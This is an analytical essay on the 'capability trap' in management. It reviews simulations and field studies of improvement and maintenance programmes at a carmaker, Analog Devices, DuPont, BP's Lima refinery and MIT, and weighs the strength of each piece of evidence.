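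In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, pressure for quick results disciplines managers and raises the firm's value, but it also reduces research and development, which benefits society more than the firm that pays for it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a parallel argument about automation. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings in wages, while most of the lost consumer spending falls on its rivals. Each firm therefore automates too much, even if all of them foresee the result. The harm here comes from lost income rather than lost capability, but in both models warning managers about the future would not be enough to change what they do.

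### Why disaster is only occasional

Cutting long-term investment is probably not usually ruinous, since many firms do it without failing. In a survey of finance chiefs and chief executives that Rahmandad and colleagues cite, 78 per cent admitted to giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Yet most large accounting studies have associated meeting earnings targets with better performance.

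In these models, favouring the short term can work while capability stays above the tipping point, because managers can restore in a good month what they took from capability in a bad one. Rahmandad and colleagues gave two simulated firms the same changing demand. One firm protected its revenue and the other protected its capability. They earned almost the same total, but the first had much steadier revenue, so investors who like steadiness would have considered it the better-run firm.

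The researchers then repeated the test with demand that had the same average and variability but happened to include two long slumps. The firm that defended its revenue kept doing so for more than a year, fell below the tipping point and collapsed. The other firm had a rougher start but survived.

They also ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of policy and variability. Firms that put capability first never failed. When demand was volatile, most firms failed if they defended revenue at all strongly. Most of those that survived had been lucky, with long spells of good demand. These survivors had high capability, steady revenue and above-average returns, so they looked like firms worth copying.

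This weakens the favourable evidence from accounting. A researcher who studies only surviving firms will see the lucky ones and miss those that pursued the same policy and closed. But the simulations support part of the defence, because above the tipping point the cuts are almost harmless. The model leaves out their benefit, which comes from investors' preference for smooth earnings, and in the model smoothing slightly reduces total revenue.

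### Telling a trap from a sound choice

Early results are a poor guide to whether a change in spending on capability was right. Rahmandad simulated one firm that raised its spending on dynamic capability from 15 to 25 per cent and another that cut it from 35 to 25 per cent. With a fixed budget, the two firms started at nearly the same profit and ended at the same higher profit. The first firm took about 20 months to regain its starting profit. The second firm's profit jumped and later slipped part of the way back. A sharp gain followed by a slow decline can therefore follow a cut that was the right decision.

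Later output figures may not settle the question either, if the damage is to skill that the firm isn't yet using. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) makes this point about firms that use AI. A firm saves on wages whether or not it keeps its supply of future experts intact, so the wage bill doesn't show whether a deployment is sound or harmful. According to the paper, the manager "is not mistaken", since the savings far exceed the measurable costs over the period that matters to the manager. The organization bears the remaining cost over a longer period, and someone has to assess people's skill directly to see it. Similarly, inspecting equipment can reveal wear that production figures don't show.

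Comparing firms could also test whether growth and competition explain neglect. If they do, neglect should be worst where budgets follow recent profit, the market is saturated and rivals are similar, and mildest where firms hold large cash reserves. Rahmandad proposed testing whether firms in markets with strong reinforcing loops invest less in dynamic capability. The capability trap requires only a shortage of time, so it should also appear in a department with a fixed budget and no competitors, such as the one that maintains pumps at a monopoly water company.

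The evidence on financial pressure is mixed. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, cites one study that found companies listed on the stock market more short-termist than private ones, and another that found the opposite. Even a clear difference would not show that financial pressure was the cause, because listed companies may have different growth prospects as well as more impatient owners.

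A third test is to provide temporary relief, such as giving a plant extra mechanics for six months. If the plant still performs better long after they have left, that is good evidence that the capability was worth building, but not that managers were wrong to neglect it. The competing firms in Rahmandad's model would also have gained from dynamic capability if they could have survived the dip. If performance drifts back to its old level, the improvement may not have been worth maintaining, or the relief may have ended before the plant reached its tipping point.

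Managers' expectations at the time would be better evidence of whether they made an error. Before cutting training or maintenance, they could write down how much output they expect to gain, what they expect to lose later and when. A manager misread the process if they expected no loss and then blamed the workers when it came, but not if they foresaw the loss and accepted it to keep the firm alive. Laboratory experiments can test for such misjudgement without rivals or funding pressure, but they can't show how often it happens in firms.

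The better policy can also change over time within one firm. The software founder may be right to skip the testing tools before launch, when he could lose his funding if he delays. Two years later, he may have customers and cash, so that reason no longer applies. If he still has no time for the tools because his engineers spend their days fixing bugs, he is in a capability trap.

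## Field studies of improvement programmes in manufacturing

Interviews can help show whether managers who neglected capability misread the process or knew what they were giving up. Repenning and Sterman developed the idea of the capability trap from interviews in a US carmaker's electronic components division. They don't name the company, but the reference list of their 1997 paper includes two case studies by Repenning with "Ford Electronics" in the title.

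With help from a team inside the division, the researchers picked two finished programmes, a clear success and a near failure. The same executive had led both, so leadership could not easily explain the difference in results. Repenning held 64 interviews with 56 people, from the executive to machine operators and design engineers. He also watched people at work and collected training material, newsletters and performance records. At first the researchers also included a third programme, but they dropped it when they found it had more to do with documents than with improvement.

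### Shorter production times

In the late 1980s, supervisors in the division's plants had to keep every machine and worker busy, and senior managers checked their figures daily. Supervisors kept large stocks of half-finished parts between machines so that a breakdown at one would not idle the next. These stocks hid faults, because a machine could turn out many bad parts before anyone further down the line tried to use one. Whenever materials managers cut the stocks, machines ran short of parts and plant managers demanded the stocks back.

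A new head of manufacturing traced one product through a plant and found that it took 18 days to make. Work that added value took up 0.5 per cent of that time, or about two hours. He toured the plants and asked, for example, why a part that had arrived in August was still in the warehouse in May.

The plants began to measure how long parts waited, and at the pilot plant production time fell by more than half in the first year. A headquarters group of four people then had every plant calculate what share of its production time added value. The division's average production time fell from about 15 days to less than five. Almost every engineer, supervisor and operator then took training in the Theory of Constraints, a method of running a plant around its slowest step. By 1995, seven years after the start, the average was under one day. Quality and profit had risen, and the plants had freed so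 much floor space that the company no longer needed two of five planned factories, saving it hundreds of millions of dollars.

### A new way of designing products

The company promoted the executive to run the whole division, including product development. He set up a task force and asked it for a design process that would raise output by 50 per cent in two years. Under the new process, engineers had to settle what the customer wanted before they began detailed design, do most of the work on computers and build one physical prototype instead of many. They also had to document each new technology in a shared library, the "bookshelf", so that later projects could reuse it. A project could not pass a point called the "wall of innovation" until all its technologies were on the bookshelf. Senior managers would review every project after each of its six phases.

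Engineers on the first pilot project did not have computers powerful enough to run the new software. When better computers arrived, the rest of the organization could not use the files they produced. The bookshelf was nearly empty because nobody had had time to fill it, and the product depended on unproven technology. One engineer stayed until midnight every night for a month to learn the software while doing his normal work. To meet the launch date, the team dropped much of the new process.

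The executive called the programme a 50 per cent success. The manager in charge thought it had met 80 to 90 per cent of its goals for the new software, but less than 20 per cent of its goals for documenting customers' requirements, managing projects and making the process repeatable. None of the engineers Repenning interviewed thought it had materially changed their work.

These judgements were made in the autumn of 1995, when only the first pilot projects had reached launch. A bookshelf of reusable designs pays off mainly on later projects, so a programme at the bottom of a worse-before-better dip would have looked much the same at that stage. A late recovery was unlikely, since engineers had largely stopped adding designs to the bookshelf, but nobody could check because few figures on the programme existed and the company later reorganized the division several times.

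### Delay, slack and the improvement half-life

Repenning and Sterman explain the contrast between the two programmes mainly by delay. Making a product never took more than about a month, so a plant could judge a change within weeks, but developing a product took over three years. The executive had to defend the manufacturing programme for a few months before its results could justify it. The product development programme needed his support for years, while staff, technology and competitors changed.

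The idea that processes improve at different speeds comes from Arthur Schneiderman, who later ran the quality programme at the chip maker Analog Devices. Schneiderman, in *Schneiderman's Half-life Method*, recalls that he came across the pattern by accident in 1984. A team that works steadily on a process tends to remove a constant fraction of the remaining defects each month. The improvement half-life is the time it takes to halve them. Sterman, Repenning and Kofman (1994), in *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs*, derive it from the way a team works:

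D(t) = Dₘᵢₙ + (D(0) − Dₘᵢₙ) e^(−φt), with φ = I × L

half-life = ln 2 / φ

D is the level of defects and Dₘᵢₙ the lowest level possible. I is the fraction of the removable defects that a team eliminates in one round of finding a cause and testing a remedy, and L is the number of rounds a month. For example, if a team eliminates a tenth of the removable defects in each round and completes a round every month, the half-life is about seven months. If each round takes three months, it is about 21 months.

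Both I and L are smaller when the process is hard to understand or when people from many departments must agree on a change. In *half life origins*, Schneiderman describes a team at YHP, Hewlett-Packard's joint venture in Japan, whose progress in reducing circuit board defects slowed to a half-life of around eight months. Most of the remaining defects came from the design of the boards, so the team had to bring in the designers. Product development involves even more departments, which helps explain why it takes so much longer to improve than a single machine. Schneiderman later wrote in *strategy+business* that the processes most in need of improvement are more complex at higher levels of the organization, which would mean that the most valuable improvements are often the slowest.

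The half-life is the rate Schneiderman expects of a team that uses the best available methods. The two programmes also differed in whether teams had time to use those methods, which the half-life doesn't measure. The plants could make more than the division could sell, because sales depended on how fast engineers designed new products. As production became more efficient, the plants met their targets early and used the spare time for training and experiments. The engineers had no such slack. The first programme's success added to their load, because the executive now had plants that he described as half empty and needed new products to fill them. One manager said "we typically never said no" to requests from outside customers.

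The two programmes are therefore less comparable than they appear. They had the same leader, but the second began under conditions that the first had created. Their approaches also differed, since the plants let workers try out their own ideas, while the engineers received rules, reviews and software that their computers could not run. With only two cases, nobody can say how much of the failure came from the delay and how much from these other differences. Repenning and Sterman mention a division of Lucent Technologies that improved both manufacturing and product development by a very different strategy, so a long delay need not make a programme fail.

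Neither programme shows a full worse-before-better course. The cycle-time programme caused some early disruption. One plant manager said that his staff shut down the line more often than they otherwise would have while they tested new ideas. But improvement began almost at once, and Repenning and Sterman report no period in which the plants did worse than before. The programme is therefore weak evidence that a long dip has to come before a lasting gain. If anything, it suggests that people keep up an improvement when the dip is too short to notice. The product-development programme required work on nights and weekends early on, but produced no later gain that anyone could measure.

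### Why people repair defects instead of preventing them

Repenning and Sterman draw on psychology to describe four biases that lead people to repair defects rather than remove their causes. One is salience, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is easy to see. A pile of faulty parts gets in people's way, while the dull cutting tool that spoiled them is hidden inside a machine. A chief engineer described the same tendency in design. Everyone sees a problem when a product is three months from launch and not ready, the engineer said, but a team that still doesn't know what the customer wants 30 months before launch is told to "quit crying and get on with it".

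Delay and uncertainty, the two drawbacks of the Work Smarter loop, both discourage people from relying on it. People under pressure want results now, and they tend to avoid risk, especially when they cannot estimate the odds.

The fourth bias is the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people spend more on something because they have already spent a lot on it. Suppose a faulty part is worth $10 as scrap and $60 repaired. It is then worth paying up to $50 for the repair, whether the part cost $20 or $200 to make. A manager who thinks of the $200 will be tempted to pay more than $50. Accounts make this more likely because they record the cost of making each faulty part, but show nothing for a defect that never occurred.

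Not all of these are errors. A firm that may run out of money has good reason to prefer early and certain output, as the models of growth and competition showed. Only the sunk-cost fallacy is a mistake in every case. The researchers also took the biases from earlier experiments and matched them with remarks from the interviews, without measuring them in the division. Some of the remarks fit a simpler explanation. To illustrate delay, the researchers quote the manager of the product-development programme, who imagined the executive telling the company's president that profits were down because of a design process that would not be fully in use for five years. That manager understood the delay and was worried about how a superior would react to it. Similarly, a project leader interviewed for the 2001 article said that he owed his promotions to rescuing projects in trouble, and people who know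 that their employer rewards rescues can neglect prevention without being biased.

### How added pressure seems to prove that workers were idle

When a production line falls short, its manager has to decide whether the fault lies with the process or the people. The people are easier to blame because they are standing next to the faulty parts and output visibly rises and falls with their effort, while a poor maintenance procedure may have done its damage months earlier. Psychologists call the habit of attributing events to people's character instead of their circumstances the fundamental attribution error, though they still debate how fundamental it is and whether it is always an error.

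Repenning and Sterman argue that, in a capability trap, experience reinforces this mistake. In their hypothetical example, a department needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Its managers think people are slacking and put pressure on them. Workers take shorter breaks and spend less time on the web, which yields two hours. They find the other four by skipping training, maintenance and improvement. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth but don't see what people skipped, so they think their pressure produced three times as much extra effort as it did.

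In what Repenning and Sterman call the self-confirming attribution error, managers blame workers for a fault of the process, then take the rise in output after they add pressure as proof. When capability later declines and output falls, the managers conclude that people are slacking again. By then workers have fewer breaks left to give up, so more of the next increase in production time comes from time spent on improvement. If they have no breaks left, all of it does, and the managers wrongly believe that their pressure has made people work harder.

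Workers help to sustain managers' false belief about them, and can make it true, by hiding the work they skip. Before the cycle-time programme, some supervisors kept their labour figures high by building up secret stocks of parts, so that they could run 800 units a day when the schedule called for 700. Design engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule. When managers discover such tricks, they have real evidence of dishonesty and tighten their controls, which gives people more reason to hide things.

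In interviews, managers and engineers explained the same failure differently. Managers said the engineers lacked discipline, and the manager in charge of the programme wondered whether the cause was Western culture or even heredity. Engineers mostly approved of the new process but said they had no time for it. Some worked from seven in the morning until eight at night and through the Christmas holiday.

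The long hours make idleness an unlikely explanation, but the disagreement doesn't prove that the managers were wrong. Nobody measured how much of any rise in output came from skipping improvement work, and the split between two hours and four is invented. The evidence from the plants is even weaker, because managers there said little about how they had judged their workers before the programme. Repenning and Sterman inferred the blame largely from harsh targets and penalties. Several managers later credited the programme's success to a decision to stop blaming people, but they already knew by then that it had succeeded. Time sheets separating production from training and maintenance, before and after a manager applied pressure, would have tested the idea directly.

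### How early success hurt Analog Devices

The quality programme at Analog Devices ran into trouble because it succeeded much faster in some parts of the firm than in others. The company makes chips that convert between analogue and digital signals, and it started the programme in 1987. Sterman and colleagues pieced the story together from interviews, company data and a simulation of the whole firm. Manufacturing improved rapidly for three years and then stalled:

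| Measure | At the start | July 1990 | July 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per million products shipped | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Deliveries on time | 70% | 96% | 89% |
| Average yield of usable chips | 26% | 51% | 49% |

Analog's share price fell from $24 in July 1987 to about $6 in November 1990. Operating income fell from $46.6 million in 1985 to $6.2 million in 1990. That year Analog cut its workforce by nearly 12 per cent, in the first layoffs of its history. Schneiderman said the number of improvement teams had grown steadily until the layoffs, and that afterwards people did not want to improve themselves out of a job.

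Sterman and colleagues trace Analog's trouble to two imbalances, the first of which was between capacity and demand. A firm can avoid layoffs only if productivity grows no faster than the sum of sales growth and voluntary staff turnover. During Analog's boom years, sales grew by 27 per cent a year and 10 to 20 per cent of staff left, so the firm could absorb productivity growth of about 40 per cent. By 1990 sales were growing by less than 10 per cent and fewer than 5 per cent of staff were leaving, so it could absorb less than 15 per cent. Yield alone had been rising by more than 20 per cent a year. Faster development of new products might have created the missing demand, but development time had hardly changed.

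The other imbalance was in costs. Analog set prices by adding a customary percentage to production costs. Between 1985 and 1989, production costs per unit fell by 16 per cent and prices by 17 per cent, but indirect costs such as research, sales and management fell by only 9 per cent. Suppose, in round numbers, that a chip sold for $100 and had production costs of $46 and indirect costs of $41, leaving a profit of $13. After these changes, the price would be $83, production costs about $39 and indirect costs about $37, leaving $7. Analog's actual operating income per unit fell by 45 per cent.

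Product development improved even more slowly than its long half-life would predict. Sterman and colleagues assumed a half-life of 24 months, at which three and a half years of steady work would have removed about 70 per cent of the avoidable time, but almost none was removed. They attributed this to how the quality staff divided their attention. The staff wanted early successes to win over sceptics, so they spent much of their time on projects likely to produce them, most of which were in manufacturing. Many engineers, who saw no results of their own, thought the programme useless. Repenning and Kieffer later advised starting with problems that a team can improve in 30 to 60 days, which carries the same risk if managers then keep supporting whatever improves fastest.

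A recession in the chip industry also hurt Analog, but the company's sales growth and profit were worse than the industry's. The simulation suggests that Analog would have done even worse without the programme. In a run without it, revenue by early 1991 was over 80 per cent lower than in the run with it, because competitors improved their quality anyway. How fast revenue falls in that run depends on how fast the researchers assumed competitors would improve. In another run, a 5 per cent higher mark-up was enough to avoid the layoffs. With a promise of no layoffs, simulated profits were lower until 1991 and higher by 1993, although the firm might not have stayed independent long enough to benefit.

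Analog did recover. By mid-1993 its shares were at about $20, and it had begun a new round of quality work, this time in product development. Sterman and colleagues say their simulation showed the recovery before they had evidence of it from the company. This supports the model better than its close fit to earlier figures does, though a reviving economy and the purchase of a competitor also helped the real company.

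Profits fell after the programme began and rose later, but performance on the factory floor improved from the start. The fall in profits was not caused by improvement work taking time away from production. A dip in profits can come from a firm's prices, its layoffs or a recession, so the dip alone doesn't show a worse-before-better dynamic, in which the firm is giving up current production to build future capability.

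### What the choice of cases leaves open

Repenning and Sterman chose the carmaker's programmes because their results were so different. Extreme cases are useful for finding possible causes, because the contrasts are large, but not for estimating how often those causes operate. Most programmes probably end between a fifteenfold improvement and near failure, and the study does not cover those.

The interviews took place after both programmes had ended. People who know that a programme failed tend to remember the warning signs, and the researchers acknowledge this hindsight bias. To limit it, they checked recollections against records and let interviewees challenge the written cases. The plants had years of data on production time and quality, but product development had very little, so the account of its failure depends more on memory.

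Repenning and Sterman also built the theory from the same two programmes they use to illustrate it. They drew causal diagrams of separate episodes, merged them into one diagram that could produce both outcomes, and went back to the data to resolve anything that did not fit. This is a sensible way to build a theory, but it guarantees that the finished diagram will fit these two programmes, so the fit does not test the theory.

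By 2001 the MIT researchers reported seeing the same dynamics in almost every organization they had studied. However, their early research looked mainly for direct parallels with Analog Devices, according to an overview of the field studies by Jones, Krahmer and colleagues. Researchers who set out to find parallels are likely to find some, so the later cases add less support than their number suggests. A stronger test would compare sites that adopted a programme with similar sites that did not, which requires a company with many plants doing the same kind of work.

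## Field studies of maintenance

By the end of 1993, only some of the American chemical company DuPont's dozens of plants had adopted its new maintenance programme. Its records therefore allow a comparison between those plants and similar ones that had not, which nobody could make at the carmaker or at Analog Devices.

Maintenance shows the worse-before-better pattern more clearly than most work because people can measure both the early loss and the later gain. Shutting down a working pump for maintenance reduces output that day, while the breakdown this prevents might not have happened for months. Costs also rise at first, since mechanics must do the extra planned work while still repairing everything that breaks.

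When a plant cuts its maintenance budget, the whole cut comes out of planned work, because the plant can't leave a critical machine broken. If repairs take 80 per cent of the budget, a 10 per cent cut halves the amount left for planned work.

### DuPont's plants

In 1991 DuPont compared its maintenance with that of the best companies in its industry. Repenning and Sterman report that DuPont spent 10 to 30 per cent more per dollar of plant value than those companies, yet its uptime (the share of time that equipment can run) was 10 to 15 per cent lower. It had more maintenance workers for the value of its plants, but its mechanics worked more overtime. It also kept too many spare parts and still paid for rush deliveries of critical ones.

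Winston P. Ledet, an experienced DuPont manager, led a team that built a system dynamics model to explain these figures. In the model, a plant could escape high costs and low uptime only by letting both get worse for a while.

The team had learned this by building the model, but it needed the cooperation of thousands of people who had not built it, so it turned the model into a board game, the Manufacturing Game. *Engaging the entire organization key to improving reliability* (Ledet, 1999) describes the game. (This is Winston J. Ledet, a principal in the company that sells the game, not the DuPont manager.) Six players run a plant on a six-foot board, moving yellow chips, which represent raw material, from one side to the other. Red chips represent defects. Players run operations, maintenance or stores, each in a role different from their real job.

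Players who neglect planned maintenance keep their costs low until the defects pile up. Those who invest in it see costs rise and uptime fall at first, then recover within a few hours of play. On the second day of the workshop, people form small teams, and each team picks a real defect in its own plant to eliminate within 90 days. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992.

At the plants that adopted the programme, the average time between pump failures rose by 12 per cent each time the plant's cumulative operating experience doubled, compared with 5 per cent at 23 similar plants that did not adopt it. Over three doublings, the total rise would be about 40 per cent at the adopting plants and 16 per cent at the others. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at the adopting plants and rose by 7 per cent at the others.

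This is better evidence than a single success story, because anything that affected all of DuPont's plants, such as a recession or a new type of pump, should have affected both groups. But the plants may have differed in other ways. The programme depended on willing participants, and a plant manager who volunteers for a maintenance workshop probably cares more about maintenance than one who doesn't. Repenning and Sterman don't explain how the 23 plants were matched to the adopters, or say whether the adopters' pumps were already improving faster before the programme began. They also give no monthly figures, so readers can't tell whether a dip came before the gain.

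Ledet, Monus and colleagues (2005), who ran the programme, later described the company as a whole in *Modeling Sustainable Organizational Change*. They report that DuPont began its push to cut maintenance costs in 1985, with training in planned maintenance and a computer system for managing the work. Annual maintenance costs had held steady at about 3.3 per cent of the plants' replacement cost. They started to fall in 1986 and reached 2.2 per cent in 1994. Repenning and Sterman put the company's avoided maintenance costs at more than $350 million a year, but the game can't have produced most of that saving, because costs had already been falling for five years when the team created it in 1991.

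After 1994 the costs started rising again and were still rising in 2005. Ledet and colleagues blame the end of the temporary team that had led the effort, since no line managers took over its job. Repenning and Sterman point to company-wide downsizing, which took people away from improvement work. A member of the modelling team had predicted that managers would reassign people once the problems were under control.

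A maintenance bill that falls for eight years and then climbs could also result from neglected equipment, which is the better-before-worse pattern. The pump figures count against this explanation at the adopting plants, where reliability rose while costs fell. For DuPont as a whole, the published series covers only costs, so it can't separate real improvement from neglect.

### The refinery at Lima

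Winston P. Ledet retired early from DuPont and took the game to other companies. One of them was BP, whose refinery in Lima, Ohio, had cut costs in the 1980s and by the early 1990s lagged well behind other American refineries. BP was considering selling or closing it. In 1994 an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer introduced the workshop there without an order from senior management, and 80 per cent of the employees eventually took part.

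Maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months. Managers had already seen this early loss in the game, so they expected it and kept going. Neither of the carmaker's programmes had shown such a clear early loss followed by a lasting gain.

The refinery's average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and the number of failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. The share of hydrocarbons burned off as waste fell from 1.5 to 0.35 per cent, and safety incidents fell to a quarter of their earlier level. These physical measures are more convincing evidence of improvement than the reported increase in profit margin per barrel, which also depends on the price of oil.

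Repenning and Sterman put the total benefit at $43 million a year and the cost at $320,000 a year. The cost almost certainly excludes the early rise in maintenance spending. A 30 per cent increase for six months would exceed $320,000 at any plant with an annual maintenance budget above about $2.1 million. Lima's budget was very likely larger than that, since the plant later saved $1.8 million a year on pumps alone.

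Some of the gain required hardly any sacrifice. In hot weather, pressure built up in the refinery's butane tanks, and operators relieved it by burning off the gas. A team traced the problem to a cooler that was too small, found a larger one among the scrapped equipment and had it refurbished. The work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

Members of that team had known about the problem and its solution for eight years. A shortage of time is a poor explanation for putting off two weeks' work for that long. Repenning and Sterman say people believed they had no time and could not make a difference, while Ledet says fixing the problem was nobody's job. The workshop may therefore have helped partly by giving a small group responsibility for a problem, which would be useful even in a plant not in a capability trap.

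Ledet claims that removing the causes of defects brings results within a year. He says the usual approach of buying computer systems, adding inspections and training planners takes three to five years and often makes performance worse first. In one of his examples, a set of pumps at Eastman Chemical failed about twice a week and took 20 hours a week to repair. The manufacturer found that they were running backwards. The team corrected this at almost no cost, and the pumps stopped failing. Such cases suggest that a plant can make its dip shallower by starting with cheap repairs to the worst problems. But Ledet was selling the method, and the 30 per cent rise at Lima shows that it does not always avoid a dip.

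The threat of closure may also explain the Lima results. In January 1996 BP announced that it would sell the refinery, and a few months later it said it had found no acceptable buyer and would close the plant. About 450 people stood to lose their jobs. Some left or moved to other BP sites, and Winston P. Ledet recalled that those who remained "had chosen to be there". They may have worked better because they were afraid of losing the refinery, or because the least committed people had gone. Ledet and colleagues regard the threat of closure as the main force behind the change, and a stronger one than DuPont's wish to cut costs.

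The timing helps somewhat to separate these causes. Pump life doubled in less than a year, which suggests that the improvement began before BP announced the sale, although employees may have feared closure earlier. But the figure of 640 failures dates from three years before the programme, so part of the drop in failures may have come before it began.

Clark USA agreed to buy the refinery for $215 million in July 1998. About 100 of its 458 employees left during the change of ownership, including many who had led the improvement work, and the formal programme stopped. Ledet and colleagues expected progress to end, but when they returned in 2003 they found performance still improving, though more slowly. If fear of closure had been the only cause, the gains should have faded once the danger passed. Ledet and colleagues give no figures for these later years.

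Ledet and colleagues also describe two other sites. On BP's Andrew oil platform in the North Sea, production efficiency rose from 58 per cent to a peak of 95 per cent, then fell back to about where it had started. The crew had begun drilling new wells, which left less effort for removing defects. A refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, run by Lima's former plant manager, kept its gains even while it was expanding. Ledet and colleagues consider several possible reasons why only two of the four programmes lasted, such as whether line managers were in charge, but they find an exception to most of them, and four sites are hardly enough to settle the question.

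### A university with money and time

Lyneis and Sterman (2016), in *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, studied MIT, where Sterman teaches and John Lyneis took his doctorate. MIT fell into the trap even though it should have been able to accept an early loss for a later gain. Unlike DuPont and BP, it has no shareholders to satisfy, and it has a large endowment and the highest credit rating. It also expects to occupy its buildings for a very long time, and because it owns them and pays to run them, it would keep any savings from maintaining them.

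Starting in 2007, the researchers interviewed 30 people, from mechanics to finance administrators. They also analysed the maintenance department's work orders, which recorded how many hours each job took and whether it was a repair or planned work. Between 2005 and 2007, mechanics spent more than 85 per cent of their hours responding to breakdowns and complaints. About 40 per cent went on urgent problems, compared with 10 per cent or less in well-run organizations. One mechanic described the job as "basically a constant fire drill". An engineering firm found over $1.4 billion of overdue work on the campus.

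*Green, Simple, and Profitable*, an earlier conference paper by Lyneis and Sterman, gives a simple example of how neglect wastes energy. Steam traps are valves that drain water from heating pipes. In a building where mechanics had replaced the traps before they failed, steam use rose and fell with the weather over 21 days. In a building with old traps, steam use stayed the same however warm it was outside.

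The conference paper, which calls the university "Alpha", explains how the pressure arose without any competitor or shareholder. Senior administrators had to divide money between maintenance and other needs such as scholarships, salaries and new buildings. They knew about the overdue work, but spending more on maintenance never seemed urgent because the buildings stayed open and their users were mostly satisfied, since mechanics responded well to complaints.

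Mechanics and their managers saw only the tight budgets. Some thought the administration doubted their efficiency, and others thought it considered them a "necessary evil". They responded by trying to do more with less. The department published figures on its backlog, the labour hours per job and how many days jobs stayed open, all of which favoured quick repairs. Improving on these measures gave administrators less reason to increase its budget.

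Employees at MIT could explain why planned work was better, and managers kept a list of equipment they would replace if they ever had the money. At the carmaker, by contrast, managers blamed engineers for lacking discipline. Because people at MIT already understood maintenance, teaching them about the trap, as the Manufacturing Game does, would not have been enough, and someone with control of the budget had to act.

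To measure how mechanics reacted to a heavy workload, Lyneis and Sterman defined work pressure, w, as the hours needed to finish all jobs on schedule divided by the hours available. Their regression gave

jobs closed per hour = normal rate × w^0.14

Doubling the pressure would therefore make mechanics close about 10 per cent more jobs per hour. The researchers found no clear effect of pressure on the length of the working week. They interpreted the faster pace as corner-cutting, which would leave more faults to cause later breakdowns. The regression alone doesn't show whether mechanics cut corners or worked harder, but mechanics said in interviews that they adjusted equipment until people stopped complaining and then moved on.

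The researchers put these estimates into a simulation of about 130 buildings from 2005 to 2030. Each building has a stock of defects, and each defect has some chance of turning into a breakdown or complaint. As buildings decay, they produce new defects faster. The university can slow this through renewal (replacing old roofs, pipes and heating systems). The table shows how much of the mechanics' work is planned under different policies.

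| Simulated policy | Spending | Planned share of maintenance work |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $19 million a year on renewal and about $15 million on maintenance at the start | Falls to 3.4% by 2030 |
| Five-year maintenance increase | An extra $5 million a year, 2010–2015 | Rises from 8% to nearly 30%, then falls back |
| Five-year renewal increase | $150 million a year on renewal, 2010–2015 | Peaks at 13%, then falls back |
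| Sustained renewal | $150 million a year on renewal, 2010–2030 | Reaches 42% by 2030 |
| Combined policy | Sustained renewal, five years of extra maintenance, efficient equipment and reinvested energy savings | Passes 70% by 2017 |

The two five-year increases fail because neither lifts the university past its tipping point. A bigger maintenance budget lets mechanics fix more defects, but the decaying buildings keep producing them. The renewal increase costs $750 million and still leaves so much overdue work that breakdowns crowd out planned work again when it ends. Sustained renewal works, but it costs nearly eight times as much a year as the university had been spending, and the share of work that is planned does not start to rise until 2016. MIT could also escape the trap without extra renewal, but only by spending at least $15 million more on maintenance every year until 2030, which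 would double the starting budget.

The size of the necessary investment depends on what the model includes. The conference version covered the maintenance department but not the decay of the buildings. In that version, a large but temporary increase in staff was enough, provided the department could put the time it saved into more planned work. Net savings took up to six years to appear. If administrators took the savings away, planned work shrank again. Employees at MIT expected administrators to do this, so they had little reason to ask for the investment.

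At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the combined policy has a present value $98.5 million higher than sustained renewal alone, and it takes 16 years to pay back its additional cost. At 9 per cent the advantage shrinks to $7.5 million. Reinvesting the energy savings makes the early loss deeper and longer but increases the eventual gain. These sums measure the value of the additions, not whether the $3 billion of renewal is itself a good investment. Compared with no change, sustained renewal costs about $2.6 billion more by 2030 and leaves $2.9 billion less overdue work, so much of the spending would go to work the university had been putting off. Lyneis and Sterman leave out benefits such as safer buildings and better conditions for research, which could make renewal more worthwhile.

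MIT changed course in 2010. From then on it borrowed $1.3 billion for its buildings, and it was raising total spending on campus renewal, including new construction, to $200 million a year. In its biology building, faulty controls had been heating and cooling the same spaces at the same time. Repairs and cleaning cost about $150,000 and saved about $360,000 a year in energy, so they paid for themselves in five months with essentially no dip. A $13 million campus-wide programme to save electricity cut costs by $4.4 million a year. These results confirm that MIT had been neglecting profitable repairs, but at MIT the long early loss and the tipping point appeared only in the simulation.

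### Who reported the results

Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the findings. Paul Monus, who led the changes at Lima, supplied the refinery figures that Repenning and Sterman report. He, Winston P. Ledet and two other practitioners wrote the 2005 comparison, and Ledet's business used the game with clients. Sterman tested a theory he had helped create on his own university, MIT, which then followed many of his recommendations.

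The 2005 paper gives some reason to trust these insiders. It reports the reversal at DuPont and the relapse on the Andrew platform, which people who wanted only to sell workshops would have had little reason to publish. A more serious problem is that poor results may go unpublished. By 1999 Winston J. Ledet had worked with more than 40 companies on reliability, but his article gives detailed results for only two, both successes. Readers have no way of knowing whether many of the others gained little.

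Plants and buildings were not randomly assigned to a programme in any of the three cases, so better management could explain some of the difference at DuPont as well as the persistence at Lima. The cases also support different parts of the theory. DuPont has a comparison group but no record of an early dip at the adopting plants. The dip was recorded at Lima, which has no comparison group. The MIT records are the most detailed, but the researchers had to simulate the path out of the trap.

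Together, the cases are good evidence that neglected maintenance can cost more than it saves and that planned work can reverse the damage. They are much weaker evidence of how large the early loss usually is or how often a plant recovers from it. Even among the successes, the early loss ranged from a 30 per cent rise in costs at Lima to almost nothing in MIT's biology building.

Most of these studies also started with organizations already in trouble. In *Designing sustainability programs to avoid and escape the capability trap*, Faghihi, Kim and Ford (2022) instead modelled a programme that had stayed out of the trap. They found that performance depended on features such as how much energy each improvement saved and how long it lasted. This finding helps with programme design, but it comes from another simulation of a single case.

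A company with many plants could run a much better test at little extra cost. DuPont could not hold workshops at every plant at once, so it could have drawn lots to decide which plants went first. Monthly records of pump failures, uptime and costs at every plant would then have shown how large the early loss was and how much of the later gain came from the programme.

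## Experiments on choices whose benefits arrive late

Laboratory researchers can assign people to conditions at random, which DuPont did not do when it chose which plants would adopt its programme first. The researchers also set the payoffs, so they know which choice is best. This lets them test whether people choose badly when the better option looks worse at first. In most of the experiments people did choose badly, but they usually chose better when the later consequences came sooner or were easier to see.

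### A simulated service firm

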